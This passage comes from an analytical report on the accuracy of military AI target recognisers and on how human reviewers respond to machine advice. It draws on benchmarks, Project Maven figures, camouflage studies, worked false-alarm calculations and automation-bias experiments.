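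A detection counts only if its box overlaps enough with the box a person drew. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. With a required overlap of 0.5, the best detector in the STORE test reached an average precision of 29.3%. No detector reached 10% on small objects seen from the air under a stricter measure, which averages the results for ten required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

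These scores are low, but they depend on how closely each box fits the vehicle as well as on whether the detector found it, so 29.3% doesn't mean that it found 29% of the vehicles. Liezenga and colleagues noticed that some scores were lower because a detector's box left out a tank's gun barrel. If a hull seen from the side is 7 metres long and the barrel adds 2.5 metres, a box around the hull overlaps the full box by 7/9.5, or 0.74. That meets the five requirements from 0.50 to 0.70 and fails the other five. A detector that drew this box around every tank and made no false alarms would score 50% on the stricter measure, even though the box might be accurate enough for an artillery crew. The researchers say that what counts as "reasonable performance" in a military setting is an open question.

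They also trained the detectors on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities. This raised one detector's score on aerial test footage from 17.5% to 27.1%, but lowered its score on ground-level test footage from 26.9% to 18.9%. All the aerial test footage came from France and all the ground-level test footage from Norway, so the test can't separate the effect of viewpoint from that of location.

An army would normally train its recogniser on military pictures, and it could adapt the software to each new region. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), a team that included the US Army Research Laboratory, tested such adaptation in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*. Using only rough labels from the new region, they improved average precision by 4% to 23% over detectors trained on the original region alone. The STORE result is best read as showing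 how a recogniser performs without this training and adaptation.

### The Air Force recogniser that was right a quarter of the time

The best-known military example of distribution shift is a US Air Force experiment. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the service, disclosed it in 2021, and Defense One reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The recogniser first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanted view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this second set.

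The 90% was the program's own confidence on data where it was mostly wrong, not its earlier test score. Defense One reports that the program performed well under perfect conditions but gives no accuracy figure for them. If 90% was its average confidence score, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 65 percentage points. Simpson's wording could also mean that the program gave a high score to nine answers in ten.

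Simpson blamed the training data. The remedy is more varied pictures, but Chinese and Russian missiles are much harder to photograph from many angles than pedestrians and streetlights.

It is unclear from the account which change caused the drop in performance, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all differed. In Shaya's radar experiments, changing the angle alone caused a drop about as large, so the angle could explain much of this one. Simpson didn't disclose how many images the testers used, or whether the program missed missiles, flagged empty ground or confused one type with another. Military Times later described the 25% as a result from "real conditions", but the program was experimental and nobody was using it in combat.

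### Project Maven's accuracy figures

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, applies computer vision to drone and satellite imagery. Its first product went to the Middle East that December to label video from ScanEagle drones. A week into the trials, it could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

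That week probably included some retraining. General Jack Shanahan, who led the project, told reporters that a real location might have more scrub or fewer buildings than the training videos showed, or animals that hadn't appeared in them. He said this made it important to refine the algorithm in the first five days of a deployment, according to UAS Vision, a drone news site.

The figures journalists now quote most often come from a Bloomberg report of late February 2024, which OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) excerpted on 29 February. Military Times, citing Pentagon data in the Bloomberg report, puts overall accuracy at roughly 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts. It puts Maven's accuracy below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the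 analysts belonged to the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that most of the training images showed deserts.

*Point, click, destroy*, The Economist's 2026 review of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, reports that models' accuracy fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines. The review doesn't date these tests, but the Afghan figure probably comes from before US forces left in August 2021.

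None of these numbers measures Maven's accuracy in late 2026. They can't be read as a trend either, because the first covers people and buildings in drone video, while the 2024 comparison used several kinds of imagery, according to Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Recognisers have improved a lot since 2024, and Maven's may have too. Jon Bateman, introducing an interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, complained that the government won't explain how the main military AI systems work, or whether they do.

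The comparison of 60% with 84% is also less informative than it looks. If the Maven figures measure overall accuracy, they could hide missed targets, because software that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate in the first section's example of 1,000 vehicles with 50 real targets. If they are the share of real tanks that each side named correctly, they don't measure false alarms. The published accounts also don't explain whether Maven and the analysts saw the same pictures, or how long the analysts had.

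An overall score also depends on how many difficult pictures the testers included. If 20% of the Maven test pictures showed bad weather and the software got 30% of those right, an overall score of 60% would mean it got 67.5% of the remaining pictures right. In a winter campaign where bad weather affected 60% of the pictures, the same software would score 45%.

### Camouflage and disguised boats

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, measured how much camouflage impairs a detector. They trained the detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage and tested it on 303 photographs of seven of those types under camouflage. On a strict measure that averages over ten overlap requirements, its score fell from 86.6 to 56.8.

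Most of the photographs were close-ups from the ground, and people could generally still see the vehicles clearly. The researchers conclude that the detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicle types apart. The loss could well be larger in images from a drone, where finding the vehicle is harder.

Stein and colleagues then used an image generator to paint camouflage onto some of the training photographs. This raised the score to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss, and performance on vehicles without camouflage held steady. Drawing black bars across the training photographs instead raised the score to 62.6, so part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles and didn't require realistic camouflage. But for one of the three kinds of camouflage in the test, the training method with the best overall result lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9, apparently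 because the generator couldn't depict that kind accurately.

*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) used images of uncrewed boats to test whether a pattern on the hull could hide a boat from camera software or make the software label it as something harmless. Even when the simulated attacker had full access to the detector, a small detector missed 6 of 33 boats it had previously found (18%) and a large one missed 8 of 35 (23%). Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points. In 420 attempts, the pattern never made the software label a hostile boat as a fishing or recreational one.

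The miss rates are rough estimates. With 6 misses in 33 images, a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 34%. The result of zero in 420 attempts is more precise, but the attempts must have reused many of the same pictures, so they amount to fewer than 420 independent trials. A boat that the camera system stops detecting can still appear on radar, and the researchers assume a check that would flag a radar track with no matching camera detection. An operator who gets that warning knows something is there but still has to work out what it is.

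Neither test included decoys, for which published measurements are scarce. Both also fixed the disguise before scoring began. In a war, an opponent can see which vehicles survive and change the disguise on the others, while the recogniser's developers collect new pictures and retrain it. A test on a fixed set of pictures covers only one round of these changes and doesn't measure how quickly either side could prepare for the next. UNIDIR (2021), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, cited the adversarial nature of war as one reason not to assume that autonomous systems will perform in the field as they did in development.

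### Demonstrations and range trials

Companies and armies also demonstrate recognisers live, usually without publishing a score. In an October 2020 demonstration, a vendor's video put the same target mark on a person and a tree. The example is useful mainly because the error was visible. Popular Science points out that soldiers can watch for a mistake that testing has revealed. If clustered radiators look like people in infrared and nobody has tested for that, soldiers have no reason to doubt the machine until after the shooting.

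A single successful demonstration is weak evidence of a recogniser's accuracy. In 2020, soldiers at Fort Liberty in North Carolina destroyed a tank that an AI program had located and identified, which the Bloomberg report called a first for the US Army. The colonel who led the unit's AI targeting work said it had shown "the art of the possible". One hit shows little more than that the program can identify a target correctly, because a program that is right only 5% of the time could also get its first target right.

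The Army's Ivy Sting 2 exercise in November 2025 used a recogniser as part of a longer chain of equipment. Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025) reports that the 4th Infantry Division spent the preceding week training models to recognise "hulks", the derelict vehicles that soldiers shoot at on the range. According to COTS Journal's *Inside Track*, a Ghost-X drone streamed video to the models, which soldiers had trained alongside contractors. When the software identified a tank, this generated a fire mission, a request for artillery to fire on it. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said that a human decided some cases, and that a person also looked at high-confidence detections before taking the targeting further.

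Ellis gave no accuracy figure and couldn't say how much time the software saved. He said the system was good at identifying one target, and that the next step was to add more for it to tell apart. That is a big step, because if a hulk is the only vehicle the models have to find, they can succeed by separating "vehicle" from "empty ground", without learning what makes a tank different from a bus.

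The models also seem to have been trained at the same range where the division used them. As with the radar benchmarks, this makes it hard to know how much they learned about the vehicles and how much about the surroundings. Hulks also don't move or run their engines, and no crew tries to conceal them. But the exercise was mainly a trial of a new command network, with six command nodes and three guns, and nobody presented it as a measurement of accuracy.

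The absence of civilians from these tests matters even more. A false alarm on an artillery range wastes a few shells, but on a road with traffic it can kill a family. Accuracy scores count false alarms and missed targets equally. Suppose two recognisers each label 1,000 vehicles and make 30 mistakes. One misses 28 rocket launchers and flags two buses as launchers, while the other misses two launchers and flags 28 buses. Both are 97% accurate, but the second puts 14 times as many buses at risk of attack, and the first leaves 26 more launchers free to fire.

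Precision and recall would reveal that difference, but they still wouldn't measure harm. The expected number of people killed through false alarms is roughly

false alarms × chance that a false alarm leads to an attack × average deaths per mistaken attack

Tests of recognisers measure only the first of these numbers. The second depends largely on whether the person reviewing the label notices that it's wrong, and the third depends on the weapon and on who is nearby.

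## How many errors a human reviewer can remove

A reviewer who catches nine out of ten wrong labels can still approve dozens of civilian vehicles as targets if the recogniser processes enough traffic. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass a drone's camera and 100 of them are military. The recogniser flags 90 of the military vehicles and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 civilian ones. It classifies 95% of all the vehicles correctly, but only 15% of the 585 vehicles it flags are military.

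A careful reviewer then checks every flag, rejecting 90% of the false ones and accepting 90% of the true ones. This reviewer approves about 50 civilian vehicles and 81 military ones. A reviewer who over-relies on the machine might reject only 60% of the false flags and accept 95% of the true ones. That reviewer would approve about 198 civilian vehicles, four times as many as before, but only four or five more military ones. These rates are assumptions, and only experiments can show how often people follow wrong advice.

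Developers can also raise the score threshold. If the recogniser then finds 70% of the military vehicles and flags 1% of the civilian ones, it produces 70 true flags and 99 false ones.

| Recogniser | Reviewer | Civilian vehicles approved | Military vehicles approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | Careful | 50 | 81 |
| Low threshold | Over-reliant | 198 | 86 |
| High threshold | Careful | 10 | 63 |
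| High threshold | Over-reliant | 40 | 67 |

With the high threshold, even the over-reliant reviewer approves fewer civilian vehicles than the careful reviewer does with the low threshold, but the recogniser misses 30 military vehicles instead of 10.

### The general formula

Let *N* be the number of vehicles, *b* the base rate, *r* the recogniser's recall and *f* the share of civilian vehicles it flags. Let *a* be the share of true flags that the reviewer accepts, and *w* the share of false flags that the reviewer wrongly accepts. Then:

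- civilian vehicles approved = *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* × *w*
- military vehicles approved = *N* × *b* × *r* × *a*

Dividing the second line by the first gives the odds that an approved vehicle is military:

odds = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*r* / *f*] × [*a* / *w*]

For the careful reviewer and the low threshold, the odds that an approved vehicle is military are 1/99 × 18 × 9, or about 1.64 to 1, so 62% of the approved vehicles are military. With the same recogniser and reviewer, that share would be about 95% if 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were military, and about 14% if only 10 were. A team that performs well against an armoured column could therefore be wrong about most of the vehicles it approves in a city where military vehicles are rare, even if the person and the machine are just as good at telling vehicles apart.

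### How long the review takes

Reviewing 585 flags takes 3.25 hours at 20 seconds each, a time that press reports have mentioned in connection with Gaza, and about 29 hours at three minutes each. The high threshold produces only 169 flags, which take about eight and a half hours at three minutes each. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists too little viewing time among the things that stop people noticing a problem.

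One reviewer working an eight-hour shift at three minutes a flag leaves 425 of the 585 flags unexamined, and about 360 of those are civilian vehicles. If the reviewer has only a veto, the weapon attacks all 360 unless someone stops it or adds more reviewers. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, found that approval and veto can give a person the same influence over outcomes, but their model leaves out time.

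### Sensitivity and criterion

Reviewers can make more mistakes because they are worse at telling vehicles apart or because they say yes on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Sorkin and Woods (1985) applied it in *Systems with Human Monitors* to people whom a machine alerts to possible problems.

In the theory, each picture gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that the vehicle is military. Military vehicles give more on average, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the amount of evidence the reviewer demands before saying yes, and a negative value means a lax standard. If *H* is the share of true flags accepted and *F* the share of false flags accepted, then:

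- *d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)
- *c* = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. The careful reviewer has a *d′* of 2.56 and a *c* of 0, while the over-reliant one has a *d′* of 1.90 and a *c* of −0.70. If only the criterion, *c*, had moved, a reviewer who accepted 95% of true flags would have accepted 18% of false ones, or 89 civilian vehicles. The over-reliant reviewer accepted another 109 because of less careful looking or some other loss of discrimination. Telling reviewers to demand stronger evidence would not restore their ability to tell true flags from false ones.

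Machine recommendations can shift the criterion without changing overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received a yes-or-no recommendation from software that was right 70% of the time. Their sensitivity did not differ significantly from that of people without help, but their criterion was 0.19 lower, and it was 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who knew more about the subject had higher sensitivity, but their criterion shifted just as much. Reviewing drone footage is a very different task, but a drop of 0.19 there would raise the careful reviewer's total from 50 civilian vehicles to 68.

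Military observers also differ much more in their threshold for reporting a target than in their ability to distinguish targets from background. Silk (1995) found this in *A Model of False Alarms in Target Acquisition by Human Observers*, which analysed US Army tests where observers searched simulated infrared scenes for vehicles. Observers' expectations mattered even more. In another test, most images contained exactly one target. When the experimenters made that target harder to find, observers reported more false targets elsewhere, although the background was identical. They had apparently learned to expect a target in every image. A reviewer who sees only flagged vehicles could develop a similar expectation.

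Sensitivity can also change. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that, in a simulated cancer search with 20 participants, sensitivity was lower with wrong computer cues than with no cues.

In Douer and Meyer's model, a rational reviewer sets the criterion for saying yes according to the base rate and how bad each kind of mistake is. The low-threshold recogniser produces 5.5 false flags for every true one. If approving a civilian vehicle is as bad as rejecting a military one, the reviewer should therefore say yes only when the evidence in the picture is at least 5.5 times as likely if the vehicle is military as if it is civilian. With a *d′* of 2.56, a reviewer using this criterion would approve about 13 civilian vehicles and 66 military ones. If approving a civilian vehicle is ten times as bad as rejecting a military one, the figures fall to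 about 1 and 35. The careful reviewer who approved 50 civilian vehicles was too ready to say yes in either case.

### When person and machine fail on the same pictures

The formula works only with the right value of *w*. An army might test its reviewers on randomly selected pictures and find that they mistake 10% of civilian vehicles for military ones. In use, though, the reviewers see only the pictures that the recogniser has flagged, and many of the false flags may come from pictures that would also confuse people, so the reviewers' error rate could be higher than 10%.

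Suppose 990 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles appear in poor images, blurred by haze or half hidden by trees. The recogniser flags 40% of these and 1.1% of the clear ones, which again makes about 495 false flags. The reviewer would mistake 55% of the civilian vehicles in poor images for targets and 5% of those in clear images, still an average of 10% across all 9,900. The reviewer now approves about 223 civilian vehicles instead of 50, although neither the reviewer nor the recogniser has become less accurate overall.

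Medical statisticians have the same problem when a patient must test positive twice. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives a formula that adds a covariance term. In the terms used here, the share of civilian vehicles that both the machine and the person get wrong is

*f* × *w* + covariance

In the example this is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.0175 = 0.0225. The corresponding correlation is only 0.27, so even fairly weakly linked errors more than quadruple the number of civilian vehicles approved. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains that correlation can also help, because more real cases pass both tests when the tests tend to recognise the same ones.

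People and image networks share some errors, though fewer than people share with each other. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) measured this with error consistency, which is 0 when two observers' errors overlap only as much as chance predicts and 1 when they fail on exactly the same images. On distorted pictures, it averaged 0.127 between networks and people, and 0.361 between people of different ages. In the example, the reviewer would approve about 138 civilian vehicles if error consistency were 0.127. If a second person with the same error rates replaced the recogniser and the value were 0.361, the reviewer would approve about 300. The pictures showed everyday objects, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a machine and a person can check each other better than two people can.

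Newer models may lose some of that advantage. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people with several kinds of network on pictures that people found progressively harder. Vision-language models' errors overlapped most consistently with human errors, though no model came close to the overlap between people. Xu and colleagues regard human-like errors as a good sign because they make a model more predictable, but a reviewer will find it harder to catch an error that looks reasonable to a person. A vision-language model could still be the better choice if it makes far fewer errors in total.

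One remedy is to give the reviewer information that the recogniser didn't have, such as a second sensor or a record of where the truck was loaded. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997), people watched for faults alongside an automatic alarm. The person and the alarm together detected faults less well as their information overlapped more. There is also a legal argument for separate checks. Renato Wolf, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, argues that the duty to verify targets applies at every stage of AI decision support, including when software classifies an object.

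### Combining two opinions

A reviewer also has to decide how much weight to give the machine's flag. In the example, a flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 18, which raises the chance from 1% to 15%. The careful reviewer's own "yes" multiplies the odds by another 9, which raises the chance to 62%. But if the reviewer says yes only because of the same dark smudge that triggered the flag, the chance stays at 15%.

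A reviewer who sees the same smudge as the machine may wrongly count the machine's advice as separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this correlation neglect. In its mathematical model, people who make this mistake still benefit from advice based mostly on information they don't already have. With moderate overlap, weak AI makes their decisions worse than no AI would, and with high overlap either the person or the machine should decide alone. If AI improves but people's use of it doesn't, letting the machine decide alone always eventually becomes the best option in the model. This result is about the quality of decisions, not who should answer for a wrong one.

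In one experiment, people settled on an estimate between their own and a machine's. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of two colours in a display, then showed them a machine's estimate and let them revise. On average, they moved 57% of the way towards the machine's estimate. This fell to 32% when the machine became much less accurate, and rose to only 46% when its accuracy returned. In both accurate phases, they would have done better by copying the machine. A reviewer who must say yes or no can't choose a number in between, so the same habit might instead shift their criterion for saying yes.

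Software can combine the human and machine judgements instead. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) collected about 29,000 human judgements of noisy photographs, each rated as low, medium or high confidence. Their model used pictures with known answers to learn how much weight to give each person's and each network's confidence. On the noisiest pictures, combining only the human and network labels gave 64% accuracy. Adding the human and network confidence scores and a correction for typical mix-ups raised this to 75%.

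They also derived how correlation limits the gain. If ρ is the correlation between the person's evidence and the machine's, the best possible sensitivity of the pair is

*d′* of the pair = √[(*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2ρ*d*₁*d*₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their separate sensitivities. The low-threshold recogniser has a *d′* of 2.93 and the careful reviewer 2.56. With no correlation, the pair could reach 3.89. At 0.4, roughly what Steyvers and colleagues estimated between people and networks, it could reach 3.30. At 0.7, their estimate for two people, it could reach only 3.01, barely better than the recogniser alone.

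### Missed targets

Even a perfect reviewer who sees only the flagged objects could approve at most 90 military vehicles, because the recogniser missed the other ten. With the high threshold, the limit is 70.

Someone would have to examine all 9,415 unflagged vehicles to recover the missing ten, which would take 52 hours at 20 seconds each. If the careful reviewer's accuracy stayed the same, they would find nine of the ten but also add about 940 civilian vehicles to the target list. Spot checks would reveal little, since a random sample of 500 unflagged vehicles would contain an average of about 0.5 military vehicles. An army could review flags for months without noticing that its recogniser had begun to miss more targets.

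## Experiments on people given machine advice about a target's identity

The example in the last section used invented rates, 10% and 40%, for how often reviewers wrongly accept the machine's false flags. Several research teams have measured how people respond when a machine gives them wrong advice about who or what is an enemy. In some experiments the advice made no detectable difference, and in others people changed their minds in about two-thirds of cases. The tasks differed a great deal, above all in whether people could check the advice.

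### Advice that nobody could check

Participants deferred most to machine advice in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), in which 135 undergraduates played drone operators for 12 rounds. In each round, a student saw eight aerial pictures of buildings, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. Each picture was marked with a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the student had to remember which mark it had carried.

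A humanoid robot, either physically present or projected on a screen, then gave its opinion. The student answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had said in its introduction that it could process such images but could make mistakes. But it did not process the images, and it disagreed with the student in half the rounds, whether or not the student was right. Nobody told the students how often they or the robot had been right.

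The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. In 61.9% of cases, they reversed the decision to fire or withdraw that their first answer implied. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their answer, so their accuracy over all 12 rounds would have been roughly 63%.

Holbrook and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 423 American adults, who reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the machine disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. The robot's humanlike appearance explains little of this, because people still reversed their answers 65.1% of the time when the machine showed its answers only in a text box.

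Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. Those online rated the machine's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who is right 72% of the time, and believes the robot is right 80% of the time, should side with the robot when they disagree, because the odds favour it by 4 to 2.6. Twelve rounds also gave people little chance to find out how accurate the robot was. A robot that was right 80% of the time would have disagreed with such a person in four or five rounds, and this one disagreed in six.

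The experiments show that people will follow an untested machine's advice over their own uncertain memory, even after seeing pictures of children and bombed buildings. They don't show that people would keep doing so after noticing the machine make a mistake. Holbrook and colleagues also state that they didn't design the task to model real image analysis. When the picture reappeared, it contained no information about the answer, whereas an analyst can usually replay the video or check another source.

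### Knowledge of AI and military training

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised five times with feedback, then completed ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

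After giving a first answer, most participants saw advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. They read that the adviser either had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice and couldn't change their answer.

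People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds that allowed it. How often they switched after AI advice depended on their background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. In the researchers' model, the probability of switching was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

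The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The participants also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing does no worse by following advice that is right half the time. The experiment is therefore a better measure of willingness to follow a machine's advice than of over-reliance on it.

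Other factors had modest effects on switching after AI advice. Harder rounds raised it by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised it by less than two.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They also separated good switches from bad ones, counting only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), and the civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592).

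Kahn and colleagues also report adjusted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These are higher than the raw rates mainly because they are based only on trials in which the advice was wrong, while the raw rates also include trials with correct advice. About half the advice was wrong, so the rates without statistical adjustment would be about 7.8% for cadets (20 divided by half of 516) and 18.0% for civilians (143 divided by half of 1,592). Adjusting for age, sex, practice score and views on AI therefore changed very little.

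The students in the robot experiment would score around 40% on this measure. Wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer in about 72% of cases, and the students switched to the advised answer in a little over half of those.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education contributed to the gap, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets may instead have been better at identifying the aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, and a person who can see that the wing tips are wrong has little reason to believe a machine's advice to the contrary. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of ability.

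Another problem is that the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had spread widely. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on technological knowledge and that the average person still knows little about AI. But they accept that wider exposure explains part of the cadets' higher scores on AI background. No adjustment can separate the effect of the year from that of the academy, because the two groups never answered in the same year. A new civilian sample would help a great deal.

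The samples differ in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries, and 57% of them were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. Fewer than half of the cadets whom the course director contacted completed the survey.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That reading seems too generous. Testing is a sensible reason to trust an adviser, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right.

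### What counts as rejecting good advice

Kahn and colleagues recorded algorithm aversion in almost the same share of trials for cadets (44.4%) and civilians (45.1%). They defined it as not switching after correct advice, a definition that can include people who had no reason to switch.

| First answer | Advice | Person's response | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the answer | Algorithm aversion |
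| Right | Right | Keeps the answer | Algorithm aversion, if trials without a disagreement count |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Automation bias |
| Wrong | Wrong | Keeps the answer | Correct rejection, if trials without a disagreement count |

The published totals suggest that trials without a disagreement do count. Each of the 236 cadets completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included AI advice. The total in the results is 516. Random advice on a question with two possible answers contradicts the person half the time, so a count of only the disagreements would have been about 260.

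If so, many of the "averse" cadets had already answered correctly. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of their trials, and they kept their answer in 229 of them. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, then about 199 of the 258 already matched the advice, and only about 59 were real disagreements. The cadets switched in about 29 of those and rejected correct advice in the other 30, or roughly half.

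That estimate is rough. The cadets rejected correct advice in 62% of real disagreements if 70% of their first answers were right, but in only about a quarter if 85% were right. The civilians probably had more wrong answers to correct, so the near-identical figures of 44.4% and 45.1% can't show that cadets and civilians were equally averse. The finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups has the same weakness. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

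The figures for automation bias are more reliable. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. The cadets' first answers were probably right more often, so they had more opportunities to be misled, yet they still followed the machine less.

### When people can see the target

In those experiments, people answered first and received advice afterwards, but a recogniser more often labels the picture from the start. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested this second arrangement on trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in an Australian Army Research Centre paper, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*.

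Each trainee played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues 500 metres away. In each of 12 clips, lasting about 20 seconds, a person appeared and eventually produced an object. The object was a rifle or a camera in one set of clips and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainee could click to shoot or let the clip run out. The researchers overlaid some clips with labels like those commercial software generates. A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had wrong ones and a third had none.

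Fifty-four trainees watched clear footage in August 2024. They made the correct decision 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong labels. The researchers suspected that the scenes were too easy for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred the footage and tested 27 new trainees in September. These trainees were right 69.4% of the time with correct labels, 66.7% with none and 72.2% with wrong ones. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round.

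These experiments are small. The blurred round had only 108 decisions for each kind of labelling, so the difference between any two kinds has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. In the clear round, the margin is about eight points. The true margins could be wider because each person made several decisions. The experiments could easily have missed the effect of a label that misled one trainee in 20, which would matter across thousands of decisions.

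The camera, which had an unusual shape, did affect the trainees. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision about a wrongly labelled person in military clothing, seen in clear footage, was 94% when the person carried a rifle and 32% when the person carried the camera, so the trainees would usually have shot the person with the camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude from other figures that participants hesitated to pull the trigger, but that is hard to reconcile with this result.

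Trainees mistook one object for another almost as often with correct labels as with no labels, though a correct label ought to prevent this error. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. That was reasonable, since half the labels were wrong, but it means the experiment can't show whether trainees would have ignored a label that was nearly always right. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest setting the software's reliability at 80% in future tests.

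They list other reasons for caution, including repeated actors, obvious threats and a pace that some participants found too slow to feel urgent. In the blurred round, more trainees said the labels had affected their choices, although this didn't show in their decisions. Harder scenes under time pressure might produce a measurable effect.

### When software recommends a strike

An officer who approves attacks may never study the original picture. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested this later stage with a close replica of a targeting system used in war. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, far more military participants than the cadet and Australian studies had combined. Schneier (2026) brought the study to a wider audience in August with *AI for Military Support*.

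Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was most noticeable when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

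The result casts serious doubt on the common assumption that officers will rubber-stamp whatever a computer proposes. However, it compares trust in software with trust in people, not with the accuracy of either, so officers could be more sceptical of the software than of the analysts and still approve too many of its targets. Calling the lower approval rate a mistake would also require knowing that the software was at least as accurate as the analysts.

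Using extra information to remove the gap is likewise an improvement if it helps officers approve sound targets and reject unsound ones. But a higher approval rate alone could mean only that officers had become more willing to say yes, as people given explanations did in Benk and Miller's experiment. The *Black Box Warfare* abstract does describe the resulting evaluations as more thoughtful.

Surveys of attitudes are also consistent with a cautious military, although they measure opinions rather than decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite Paul Lushenko's 2025 experiment on trust in AI in the US military, and a 2024 study of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, as showing that some military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of its proper use and oversight. The 2025 study is a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge scenarios that vary in several features at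 once.

The West Point cadets were more likely than the civilians to call AI exciting and beneficial, but also more likely to worry about its dangers. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points.

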